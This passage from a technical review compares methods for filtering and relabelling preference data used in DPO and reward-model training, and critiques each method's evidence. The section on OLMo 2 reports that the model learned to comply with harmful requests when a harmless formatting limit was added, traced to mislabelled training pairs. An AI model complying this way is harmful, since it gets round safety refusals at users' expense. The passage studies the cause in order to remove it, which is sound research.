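| 64% chosen by a reward model's margin | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% chosen by LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The 36% that LossDiff-IRM discarded | 61.2% | 58.3% |

This resembles the third row of the invented table. The discarded pairs still improved both policies on AlpacaEval, but the policies did better without them. Every run used two passes over its data, so training on all pairs took about 1.6 times as many updates as training on the selected ones. This difference is unlikely to explain the gain, because random subsets the same size as the selected set involved equally few updates and did no better, or only negligibly better, than the full dataset. The discarded set is harder to judge because it was little more than half the size of the selected set and wasn't compared with a random set of its own size.

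The paper's headline 13.58% gain is relative to the starting win rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average relative gain over four benchmarks was 11.4%, or 8.8 percentage points.

Training Qwen on the validation pairs alone, a quarter as many as the training pairs, gave a win rate of 67.8%, compared with 63.9% for the training pairs and 63.8% for both sets together. For Llama, the figures were 73.3%, 78.4% and 73.2%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that UltraFeedback contains much low-quality data, but good data with a lot of repetition could also produce Qwen's results. Llama's 5-point drop when the validation pairs were added to the training pairs is harder to explain, because both sets came from the same dataset. It may reflect variation between runs, in which case some of the smaller differences in the table above mean little.

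They also argue that a pair's value depends on the model. The formula supports this because a pair's influence falls as a policy learns it, so a pair that is new to one policy may be redundant for another. LossDiff-IRM also selected more similar sets of pairs for models from the same family than for models from different families. A stricter test would train each model on the pairs selected for another model. If a pair's value depends on the policy, developers running iterative DPO would have to repeat the selection as the policy changes, and a label such as "harmful" would hold only for one stage of training.

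### Removing the worst tenth

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested whether removing harmful pairs improves a reward model rather than a policy. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, without the posts being summarised. They ranked the pairs by their influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the worst ones and retrained from the original checkpoint. For comparison, they removed pairs either at random or by gradient similarity.

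Removing the 10% of pairs ranked most harmful by influence raised accuracy by 1.5%. This was better than the two other methods at that level, but the gain was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. Gradient similarity did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but was better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs ranked most helpful by gradient similarity reduced accuracy to chance, whereas removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%.

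Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the model learns something new from a helpful pair, where the loss surface is fairly flat and the Hessian adds little. A harmful pair conflicts with most of the data, and detecting the conflict requires information about curvature. This is speculation, and it fits poorly with their finding that the two methods largely agreed on which pairs were worst.

The finding matters for the truncated influence function, which also leaves out the Hessian. Training a policy only on the third of pairs with the lowest influence scores did damage it, so gradient similarity can find harmful pairs in bulk, though picking out the worst few per cent of a dataset may be harder.

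### Tracing one bad habit

Harm is easier to demonstrate when it takes a specific form. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies OLMo 2, an open model whose DPO dataset of 378,341 pairs is public. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It had refused the same requests before DPO.

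To find the cause, the researchers measured how the model's internal activations differed between its new, compliant answers and its earlier refusals. They also measured the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the first. The matches included pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

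They modified the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, 8% of the dataset, and repeated the DPO training. Removing these pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers from nearly 8% to 2.9%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 1.7%. Reversal worked better because many of the labels were clearly wrong, and the reversed pairs taught the model to refuse. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge, and both alternatives reduced harmful answers less. The retraining results are strong evidence that these pairs as a group caused the harmful answers, but the ranking doesn't establish that each pair was harmful or that the pairs were bad for anything else.

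### PrefCleanBench

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) used the benchmark PrefCleanBench to compare 13 methods of cleaning preference data. Most have one version that removes suspicious pairs and another that flips their labels.

| What the method looks for | Versions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | Remove, flip |
| Smallest average margins from eight models trained on the same dataset | Remove, flip |
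| All six public reward models prefer the rejected response | Remove, flip |
| More than half of the six prefer the rejected response | Remove, flip |
| Complex prompts, or prompts that cover varied subjects | Keep 6,000 by complexity, keep 6,000 by diversity |
| How much the prompt helps a language model predict the responses | Remove by chosen response, remove by the gap between responses, flip by that gap |

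They applied each method to four datasets, then trained Llama 3 8B with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, followed by DPO. Cleaning therefore affected both stages, so the results can't be attributed to DPO alone. A separate reward model scored the final responses. The table below shows its average scores for some of the methods. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

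| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

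Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average on all four datasets. With four other base models, it did better than no cleaning in 11 of 16 tests. The other five tests all used UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

Removing the marked pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels, the opposite of the OLMo 2 result. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked and found many vague prompts, such as a bare greeting, that led to generic or invented answers. When both answers are poor, flipping the label doesn't produce a good example. Some of the marked labels were correct, so flipping them introduced errors.

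On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models reverse nearly halved the average score. Removing every pair that a majority reverses, which includes those same pairs, produced the best score of any method. A simple account of label quality doesn't explain both results, and unstable training may be partly responsible.

Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare answers to 200 prompts from policies trained on cleaned and original data. They report the share of wins and ties together, so two identical policies could score well above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 cleaning methods scored at least 58%, but ten had a lower average reward than no cleaning. The main comparisons show that a cleaned dataset can produce a better policy, but they don't include random subsets of the same size, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from removing those particular pairs.

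### When the judge shares the selector's bias

All these comparisons depend on the method used to evaluate the final policy. If a filter and a judge both overrate headings, the filter will keep pairs that favour headings, the policy will learn to use headings, and the judge will score this as an improvement.

A small bias in the judge can make filtering appear to improve a policy. Suppose a policy trained on filtered data uses headings in 80% of its answers, a policy trained on all the data uses them in 50%, and the answers are otherwise equally good. When only one of two answers has headings, the judge picks that answer 75% of the time. The filtered policy's answer is the only one with headings in 40% of comparisons, and the other policy's is in 10%. In the remaining 50%, the judge picks each policy equally often. The filtered policy's win rate is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5,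 or 57.5%, although readers who don't care about headings would see no difference. Comparing against a policy trained on a random subset doesn't correct for this, because random selection doesn't favour headings as the filter does.

PrefCleanBench has some overlap of this kind. GPT-4o both cleans data and judges policies, although the cleaning methods that use it did not score especially well when it was the judge. The main scoring model was not one of the six voting models, but one of the two models that Yeh and Li used as a further check belongs to the same QRM series as a voting model. The other, OffsetBias, favoured bold text in the formatting tests described earlier, as did ArmoRM, one of the voting models. Agreement among these evaluators is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated ones. Yeh and Li also report significant agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators,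 but on only 50 prompts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoided the most direct overlap between labeller and judge, since GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Qwen3-32B or GLM-4-Plus judged the policies. They call their results length-controlled, but the formula they give counts only wins and ties, and their only adjustment is to tell the judge to ignore length. If LossDiff-IRM selects pairs that favour longer answers, some of its advantage could come from length.

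Using a different model as judge doesn't guarantee independence. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language model judges favoured models trained on data from a model related to the judge, especially on subjective questions and when the trained models were smaller. *UDA* (2025) compared several judges on the same answers and found that some overrated their own answers while others underrated them, so no single correction would suit every judge.

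A developer can test for a shared bias by comparing the two policies only on answers with similar length and formatting, or by asking people who did not label the data to compare the policies' answers. For mathematics and code, an answer key or a set of tests can replace the judge.

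## Filtering pairs with several reward models

The best cleaning method in PrefCleanBench removed the pairs in which most of six reward models scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. A majority vote uses only which response each model scores higher, so a score margin of 0.1 counts as much as a margin of 6. *Less is More* (Deng et al.) proposes BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection), which also uses the size of each margin. BeeS keeps the pairs with the widest combined margins, which should offset the parameter shrinkage that noisy labels cause.

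### How BeeS scores a pair

1. Train a small model. Deng and colleagues took 2,000 random pairs from the dataset and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on them with DPO.
2. Compute two margins for every pair: an external one from Skywork's scores and an implicit one from the small model.
3. Clip each margin m to a range from L to U, then rescale it to a value between 0 and 1: p = (clip(m) − L) / (U − L). L is −2 for both margins. U lies near the top of the margins in the dataset, with only a few dozen pairs above it.
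4. Combine the values from all the sources into one score.
5. Rank the pairs by this score and keep as many of the top ones as the training run needs.

The combined score is the product of the p values, divided by that product plus the product of the (1 − p) values. For two sources:

P = p1 · p2 / ( p1 · p2 + (1 − p1) · (1 − p2) )

Deng and colleagues argue that a small model is good enough for the first step because implicit margins from models of different sizes correlate strongly. In iterative DPO, they train the small model only in the first round and repeat the other steps in every round.

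Suppose that U is 8 for both sources, so p is (m + 2)/10. Some invented pairs would then score as follows.

| External margin | Implicit margin | Rescaled values | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 7.9 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 7.9 | −2 | 0.99 and 0 | 0 |

Values of 0.9 and 0.1 cancel out, while two values of 0.6 reinforce each other.

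Deng and colleagues call the rule strict because a low margin from any single source is supposed to push a pair down the ranking, but a very wide margin from the other source can make up for it. The pair with 0.99 and 0.30 ranks above the pair that both sources put at 0.85, because the formula multiplies odds, and odds of 99 to 1 and 3 to 7 come to about 42 to 1. Ranking pairs by the smaller of their two values would fit the description better, since it would put the first pair at 0.30. The exception probably affects few pairs, because U is so high that hardly any reach 0.99.

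Most of the strictness comes from the rescaling. A margin of zero is no evidence either way, so a proper Bayesian calculation would treat it as a probability of 0.5 and leave the other source's probability unchanged. Here it counts as 0.2, which lowers a probability of 0.9 from the other source to 0.69. A margin of −2 or below counts as 0, which excludes the pair unless the other source's probability is exactly 1, in which case the formula is undefined.

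This lower bound is much stricter for the implicit margin than for the Skywork margin. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a Skywork margin of −2 means a 12% chance that the chosen response is better. The implicit margin leaves out β, so with β at 0.1 the same −2 means a 45% chance. The small model, trained on 2,000 pairs, can therefore exclude a pair that it scores as nearly a tie.

### The independence assumption

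The formula is correct only if the two sources err independently once the true preference is known. If they are copies of each other and both give 0.8, the second adds nothing and the right answer is still 0.8, but the formula gives 0.94. (It also assumes even odds before either margin is known. Changing that would alter every score but not the order of the pairs.)

BeeS uses the scores only to rank pairs, so overconfidence does harm only when it affects some pairs more than others, as it does when the sources share a bias. Suppose both sources overrate long answers and give 0.8 to a pair whose chosen response is merely longer. The pair's combined score is 0.94, which ranks it above a pair with values of 0.95 and 0.40, whose combined score is 0.93. Pairs that depend on a shared bias therefore tend to rise in the ranking, even though they are the most important ones to filter out.

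For the iterative experiments, Deng and colleagues name no reward model other than Skywork for scoring the new responses, so Skywork presumably built the max–min pairs as well as supplying the external margin. If so, that margin can never be negative, and only the small model's margin can contradict a label. If the small model's 2,000 training pairs also came from the first round, as the description of the method implies, it too learned from Skywork's labels. The filter would then be a much less independent check than the comparison of two external reward models that motivated it.

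### Three rounds with a quarter of the pairs

Deng and colleagues tested BeeS on two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, the base model after supervised fine-tuning and the instruction-tuned version. Each of three rounds used 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts with five responses per prompt. The baseline was standard iterative DPO on all the resulting pairs, while BeeS kept 5,000 pairs per round. Here are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled figure first and the raw one second.

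| Round | Base, all pairs | Base, BeeS | Instruct, all pairs | Instruct, BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 / 13.4 | 16.4 / 13.1 | 40.5 / 43.9 | 42.2 / 45.7 |
| 2 | 23.1 / 22.5 | 23.8 / 24.2 | 42.5 / 49.2 | 46.4 / 50.6 |
| 3 | 29.0 / 30.9 | 32.3 / 33.9 | 44.5 / 53.1 | 48.5 / 55.0 |

The best policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.49% and a raw win rate of 54.99%. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) After three rounds, the four gains over training on all pairs ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 points and averaged about 3. On the base model, BeeS was slightly behind in the first round but ahead later. The filtered policies' final answers were 6% shorter for the base model and 3% shorter for the instruction-tuned one, so longer answers don't explain the gains.

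These results are good evidence that many of the pairs were redundant, since removing three quarters of them made neither policy worse. They are weaker evidence that BeeS chose the right quarter, because the experiment has no run on 5,000 random pairs. Every run made two passes over its data, so the baseline made four times as many updates per round, and those extra updates could explain some of the difference.

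Deng and colleagues didn't repeat any run with a different random seed either. They describe experiments with language models as costly and "relatively robust". The instruction-tuned model's raw gain of 1.9 points could easily be chance, since the benchmark's sampling error is about 3.5 points for a win rate near 50%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern because both models improved, but two models are a small sample.

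They attribute the redundancy to ambiguous pairs with small margins, which usually had low-quality prompts. Each prompt supplies one pair, so dropping a pair drops its prompt for that round. BeeS therefore partly filters prompts. It favours prompts whose answers vary widely and may discard those whose answers are all good or all bad. A general chat benchmark might not reveal what the policy fails to learn as a result.

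Filtering cuts the data fourfold but reduces computing time by less, because the developer has already generated and scored the pairs before filtering them. On four A100 graphics processors, generating the responses for one round took about 1.5 hours and scoring them took about 2. Two training passes over the full UltraFeedback dataset took about 9 hours, which implies roughly 3 hours for 20,000 pairs and 45 minutes for 5,000. Filtering would shorten a round from about 6.5 hours to a little over 4, not counting the time to train the small model and score pairs with it.

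### Random subsets of fixed data

Deng and colleagues compared selected pairs with random pairs on fixed datasets. They selected 6,000 pairs, about 10%, from each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and Llama-UltraFeedback. The second consists of max–min pairs of responses written by the instruction-tuned Llama model and ranked by PairRM. They report these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

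| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, base | Llama-UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 22.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Random 10% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| 10% by Skywork's margin | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| 10% by implicit margin | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| 10% by BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
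| All | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

The last column is the closest substitute for the missing control because the policy being trained wrote the responses. Training on a random tenth of those pairs worked almost as well as training on all of them, so most of the data was redundant regardless of how the developer selected the subset. Selecting pairs with BeeS scored about 5 points higher than selecting them at random. PairRM had built these pairs, so Skywork's margins added a second reward model's judgement.

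The base model needed more of the same data. It scored 8 points lower when trained on a random tenth of Llama-UltraFeedback than when trained on all the pairs. Redundancy therefore depends on the policy as well as the pairs, and a figure such as "75% redundant" applies only to the model and recipe that produced it.

Combining the two margins with BeeS improved on the better single margin by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. But the better margin was the implicit one on UltraFeedback and Skywork's on Llama-UltraFeedback, so a developer wouldn't know beforehand which to trust. The difference was larger when Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Random pairs gave a win rate of 46.5%, compared with 30.8% for pairs chosen by implicit margin, 66.3% for Skywork's margin and 83.3% for BeeS. On the helpful-and-harmless dialogues, the implicit margin alone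 did slightly better than BeeS, at 92.3% against 90.3%. The main benefit of combining margins seems to be protection against relying on a single margin that selects poor pairs.

The full summary dataset gave 36.8%, worse than 2,000 random pairs. Using less data helped there even without a good selection rule. The iterative experiment had no random control, so the effect of its selection rule can't be separated from the effect of using less data.

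Deng and colleagues also compared 10% of the data with all of it on three other instruction-tuned models, without random controls. The length-controlled gain was 8.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, 6.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 0.2 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

### Other ways to use agreement

A developer can keep a disputed pair instead of discarding it. For image generators, Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025, *BalancedDPO*) give the pair the label that most scorers prefer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *DT2IT-MRM*) flip some labels and ask language models about others. Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM) trains two reward models that select data for each other (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025, *Two Minds Better Than One*). Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR) compares two judgements from the policy itself, without a second model (Zhou, Guo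 and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*).

| Method | What happens to disputed pairs | Main extra cost | What the experiments trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeeS | The lowest-ranked 75% to 90% of all pairs go | A small DPO run, then two margins per pair | Policies |
| BalancedDPO | They stay, with the majority's label | Four scorers for each pair | Image-generating policies |
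| DT2IT-MRM | They get a new label, and only ties go | Several reward models and language models, plus repeated training | Reward models, with a small policy test |
| CRM | They sit out the current pass over the data | Training a second model | Reward models and policies |
| SCIR | They sit out the current DPO update | Four judging prompts per pair at each step | Policies |

Only BeeS and SCIR have results from repeated rounds of DPO on new responses.

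### Majority vote between image scorers

BalancedDPO uses four scorers. Human Preference Score (HPS) and PickScore predict which image people would prefer, CLIP measures how well an image matches the prompt, and an aesthetic model rates its appearance. For each pair of images, every scorer contributes +1 if it rates the first image at least as highly as the second, and −1 otherwise. The sign of the sum determines the chosen image, and training continues with a version of DPO for image generators.

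Voting avoids the problem of scores on different scales. Suppose three scorers rate the first image higher by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, while a fourth, which uses a wider scale, rates the second higher by 1.5. Adding the raw scores selects the second image, but a vote selects the first by three to one. However, a vote gives a strong disagreement no more weight than a weak one. If the rescaled values are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, a majority vote accepts the label, while the BeeS formula gives it a score of only 0.15.

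With four scorers, a vote can also end two to two. If each scorer were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, 26% of pairs would tie. By the printed formula, a tied pair sums to zero and has no effect on training. According to the accompanying text, however, the label is −1 whenever there is no majority for the first image, so every tied pair would be labelled in favour of the second.

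Tamboli and colleagues object to training on each scorer's label separately because opposite labels produce gradients that cancel. Cancellation is only a problem if one image is better and the scorers can jointly identify it. When two scorers prefer one image and two prefer the other, a cancelled gradient may be the best outcome available.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, on Pick-a-Pic, a public set of image pairs. The table shows the trained model's win rate against the original under each of the four scorers.

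| Labels from | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| One random scorer per step | 83.8% | 56.2% | 49.2% | 38.0% |
| CLIP alone | 11.5% | 57.9% | 58.9% | 63.3% |

The model trained on majority-vote labels did best on every measure in the table, although a model trained on HPS's labels alone scored higher on HPS, at 89.9%. The same scorers were used to label the pairs and to evaluate the models, so the results can't reveal a bias that the scorers share. It is also hard to explain why the model trained on majority labels did far better on CLIP's scores than the model trained on CLIP's labels, at 78.5% against 57.9%. If label quality were the main influence, CLIP's labels should have had the advantage on that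 measure.

BalancedDPO also replaces the reference model with the current policy every 100 steps, which may matter more than the majority vote. With a fixed reference, majority voting did worse than DiffusionDPO, an earlier method without multi-scorer voting, on HPS (63.0% against 70.7%) and PickScore (47.1% against 56.2%). It did better on CLIP (60.9% against 57.2%) and slightly better on the aesthetic score.

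### Flipping and relabelling

DT2IT-MRM cleans data for multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images. Its rule for an existing dataset has three steps.

1. Several reward models vote on each pair to estimate how strongly they prefer the chosen response. A negative strength means that they favour the rejected one on balance. The method sorts the negative pairs by strength and flips the labels of the more negative half.
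2. The developers' own reward model scores every pair. If it agrees with the current label, the pair stays.
3. Several language models that can read images judge the remaining pairs. Each compares the two responses twice, in both orders, to reduce the effect of position. The majority decides the label, and a tie removes the pair.

For example, 200 out of 1,000 pairs might have a negative strength. The method would flip the labels of 100 of these and leave the other 100 for the later steps. If the developers' reward model then disagreed with 150 labels, the language models would judge only those 150 pairs, which takes much less compute than judging all 1,000.

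The developers then train a new reward model on the cleaned data, use it to repeat the second and third steps on the whole training set, and train again. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran this cycle twice, adding different public datasets each time.

A reward model trained on 470,000 pairs built in-house ranked 79.4% of benchmark pairs correctly across three benchmarks. Adding the public datasets without cleaning brought the total to 942,000 pairs and lowered accuracy to 75.5%. With cleaning, the total was 929,000 pairs and accuracy was 80.5%. The cleaned set was only about 1% smaller, so the benefit must have come mainly from changing labels or from removing a few very damaging pairs.

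This seems to conflict with PrefCleanBench, where removing suspicious pairs usually worked better than flipping them. One difference is that DT2IT-MRM checks each flipped label against the trained reward model and sends it to the language models if the two disagree. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't report results for removing the disputed pairs instead, so it's unclear which would work better in their case.

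The results also varied between benchmarks. On the smallest (170 test samples), the uncleaned data gave higher accuracy than the cleaned data, 92.9% against 89.4%. That benchmark comes from the same project as one of the added datasets, so cleaning may have removed preferences that the benchmark rewards.

The second step can't catch a mistake that the trained reward model and the label share, even with repetition. Because the two agree, the pair never reaches the language models, and training on it strengthens the mistake for the next cycle.

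Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used their reward model to build preference pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter image-and-text model on them with DPO. The model's score on the LLaVA-in-the-Wild benchmark rose from 78.7 to 84.6, compared with 80.6 and 82.5 when the pairs came from two existing reward models. This shows that the reward model is useful for labelling, but it doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because they didn't train a policy on labels from a reward model trained on unfiltered data.

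### Two reward models that select for each other

CRM filters pairs while training two reward models on the same batches. Each model ranks the pairs in a batch by its own margins and selects the highest-ranked share, and the other model trains on that selection. The share is one minus the expected proportion of wrong labels. With a batch of 64 and an expected 20% of wrong labels, each model would pass about 51 pairs to the other and leave out 13. The rankings change as the models learn, so a pair left out of one pass can be selected in the next.

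Each model selects training pairs for the other because a model that selects its own tends to keep the pairs that confirm its mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested a version in which each model selected its own pairs, and it did worse. They also sort the pairs before each pass so that training moves from wide margins to narrow ones, which is meant to keep the two models at a similar level.

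They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. The models' average accuracy over several test sets was as follows.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 63.4% | 68.2% |

CRM helped even when nobody had flipped any labels, which suggests that the original data contained errors or pairs not worth learning from.

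The largest gains, 10 to 11 points at each share of flipped labels, were on RewardBench after training on Anthropic's dialogues. With 40% of labels flipped, overall accuracy rose from 64.4% to 74.4%. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 72.5% to 86.2%, but accuracy on hard chat pairs fell from 44.1% to 34.9%, further below chance. Filtering for wide margins may leave a model with too few close comparisons to learn from, although the same fall didn't occur with 20% of labels flipped.

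CRM also led to better policies. Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained policies with PPO against each reward model and had GPT-4 compare their answers with reference answers. On requests for help, the CRM policy won 44% of comparisons and lost 14%, while the policy trained with ordinary reward modelling won 32% and lost 25%. On summaries, the CRM policy won 51% and lost 12%, while the other policy won 31% and lost 27%.

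The method also works with DPO, where two policies select pairs for each other by implicit margin. With 40% of labels flipped, wins on requests for help rose from 70% to 80%. On prompts that test harmlessness, wins rose from 61% to 71%, but losses also rose from 9% to 17%, so much of the apparent gain came from fewer ties.

These fixed datasets with random flips suit this method well. Two models that start differently are unlikely to learn the same random errors early in training, so each can catch some of the other's. But a frozen reward model's preference for headings would be consistent across thousands of pairs, so both models would probably learn it. Training two models also roughly doubles the compute, which is easier to accept for a reward model that a developer trains once than for a policy trained in every round.

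### Two judgements from the same policy

SCIR addresses self-rewarding training, in which the policy labels its own responses. Such a policy can judge a pair of responses in two ways, either as a language model prompted to compare them or through the implicit reward that results from DPO. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with ordinary self-rewarding and found that the two judgements disagreed on 49.5% to 52.5% of new pairs, about as often as if each had been made at random.

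Disagreement at that level can occur when only one judge is choosing at random, because that judge will disagree with the other half the time, however good the other is. Keeping only the agreed pairs then doesn't improve the labels. If the implicit reward is right 70% of the time and the prompted judge chooses at random, 70% of the agreed labels are correct. If the prompted judge is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, 78% are. Filtering by agreement therefore needs two competent judges to help much. On RewardBench, the prompted judge in the self-rewarding runs was right about 50% of the time for the base Mistral model and 60% for the instruction-tuned one.

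SCIR therefore tries to improve the judges as well as filter the data. In each round, the policy writes four responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and two of the four are picked at random, rather than as the best and worst, to form an unlabelled pair. At every training step, both judges predict which response is better. The prompted judge's prediction is an average over two wordings and both orders of the responses. If the judges agree, DPO trains on the pair with that label. A separate consistency loss pulls the two predictions together when at least one is confident. The labels come from the current policy at each step, so they can change during a round.

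Three rounds of SCIR raised the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding training left it almost unchanged, at 10.7%, and training on Skywork's labels raised it to 15.9%. SCIR raised the instruction-tuned Mistral's win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, while self-rewarding training again had almost no effect.

Surprisingly, the policy's own judgements beat labels from Skywork, a strong reward model. Zhou and colleagues suggest this happened because Skywork was judging responses unlike those it was trained on. But SCIR also differs from the Skywork run in other ways, including fresh labels at every step, length correction and the consistency loss, so the result doesn't show that self-agreement is a better filter than Skywork.

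Their ablation partly separates the effects of these parts. They ran the third round from the second-round policy, which was at 18.5%, leaving out one component at a time. The full method reached 24.9%, the version without the consistency loss 22.7%, and the version without selective DPO 22.4%. The last version seems to drop DPO entirely, because Zhou and colleagues credit its improvement to the consistency loss. None of the runs measures the filter's effect by applying DPO to all the pairs or to a random subset the same size as the filtered set.

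The consistency loss also makes agreement harder to interpret. Two judges trained to match will agree on more pairs even if neither has become more accurate, so the filter removes fewer pairs. Zhou and colleagues checked for this on RewardBench and found that, for the instruction-tuned model, labels on which the judges agreed became more accurate from round to round under SCIR and less accurate under ordinary self-rewarding training. In these runs, the judges were not merely converging on each other's mistakes.

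## Choosing pairs by score gap, difficulty or at random

The filters in the previous section all compare two or more judgements of the same pair. A developer can also choose pairs using only scores that are already available, such as the reward model's scores or the policy's implicit rewards. Researchers have proposed several such rules. Most did better than max–min selection or a random subset in the papers that introduced them, but they select different, sometimes opposite, kinds of pairs.

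### Max–min pairs as N grows

Sampling more responses per prompt should give max–min selection better chosen responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and scored the responses with ArmoRM.

The instruction-tuned Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO. The table shows its win rate after training on max–min pairs. The middle column gives the average gap between the highest and lowest scores, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution.

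| Responses per prompt | Average gap, in standard deviations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

Increasing the number of responses from two to five improved the policy a great deal, but going beyond 20 made it worse. The training loss kept falling as the number of responses grew, so the decline did not show in the loss. None of the other three models improved steadily either. Results fluctuated for the Llama base model and similarly for the Mistral base model, while the instruction-tuned Mistral improved slightly before it declined.

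### Pairs at set distances from the mean

Xiao and colleagues then sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They selected seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These can form 21 different pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each of the four models and trained 84 policies.

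In most cases, the best pair had a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response two below it. The instruction-tuned Llama reached 48.2% with these pairs, about 3 points more than with max–min pairs from five responses. With max–min pairs from the same 200 responses, it reached only 43.1%, so changing the selection rule alone added about 5 points.

Most of that gain comes from changing the rejected response. Keeping the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and replacing only the lowest-scoring one raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%. A second experiment, with 400 responses per prompt, shows the same pattern in more detail.

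| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two above | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, win rates are almost the same for any rejected response that scores between the mean and two standard deviations below it. Win rates fall clearly only when the rejected response is the lowest-scoring one or scores close to the chosen one.

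Xiao and colleagues also tried rejected responses three and four standard deviations below the mean and found them no better than the lowest-scoring one. The test's design partly explains this result. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 scores is less than three standard deviations below the mean for about three quarters of prompts, so both rules usually pick the same response.

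### Why the worst response teaches little

They attribute the decline to overfitting. For large n, the highest of n normally distributed scores is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation, and the lowest is equally far below. The gap therefore grows as 2σ√(2 log n), and they argue that a wide gap saturates the DPO loss, leaving little to learn.

However, the DPO loss does not contain the reward model's scores, so a wide reward gap weakens the update only once the policy's implicit margin is also wide. The margin could widen quickly if the lowest-scoring of 200 responses is obviously broken, which would fit the low training loss. The policy also gains little from learning to avoid such a response, since it writes one that bad only about once in 200 attempts.

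A low β may contribute to the decline. Three of the four models were trained with a β of 0.01, the value at which Deng and colleagues saw models trained on large-margin pairs produce garbled text. The fourth, the instruction-tuned Mistral, used 0.1 and was the only one to improve slightly before declining.

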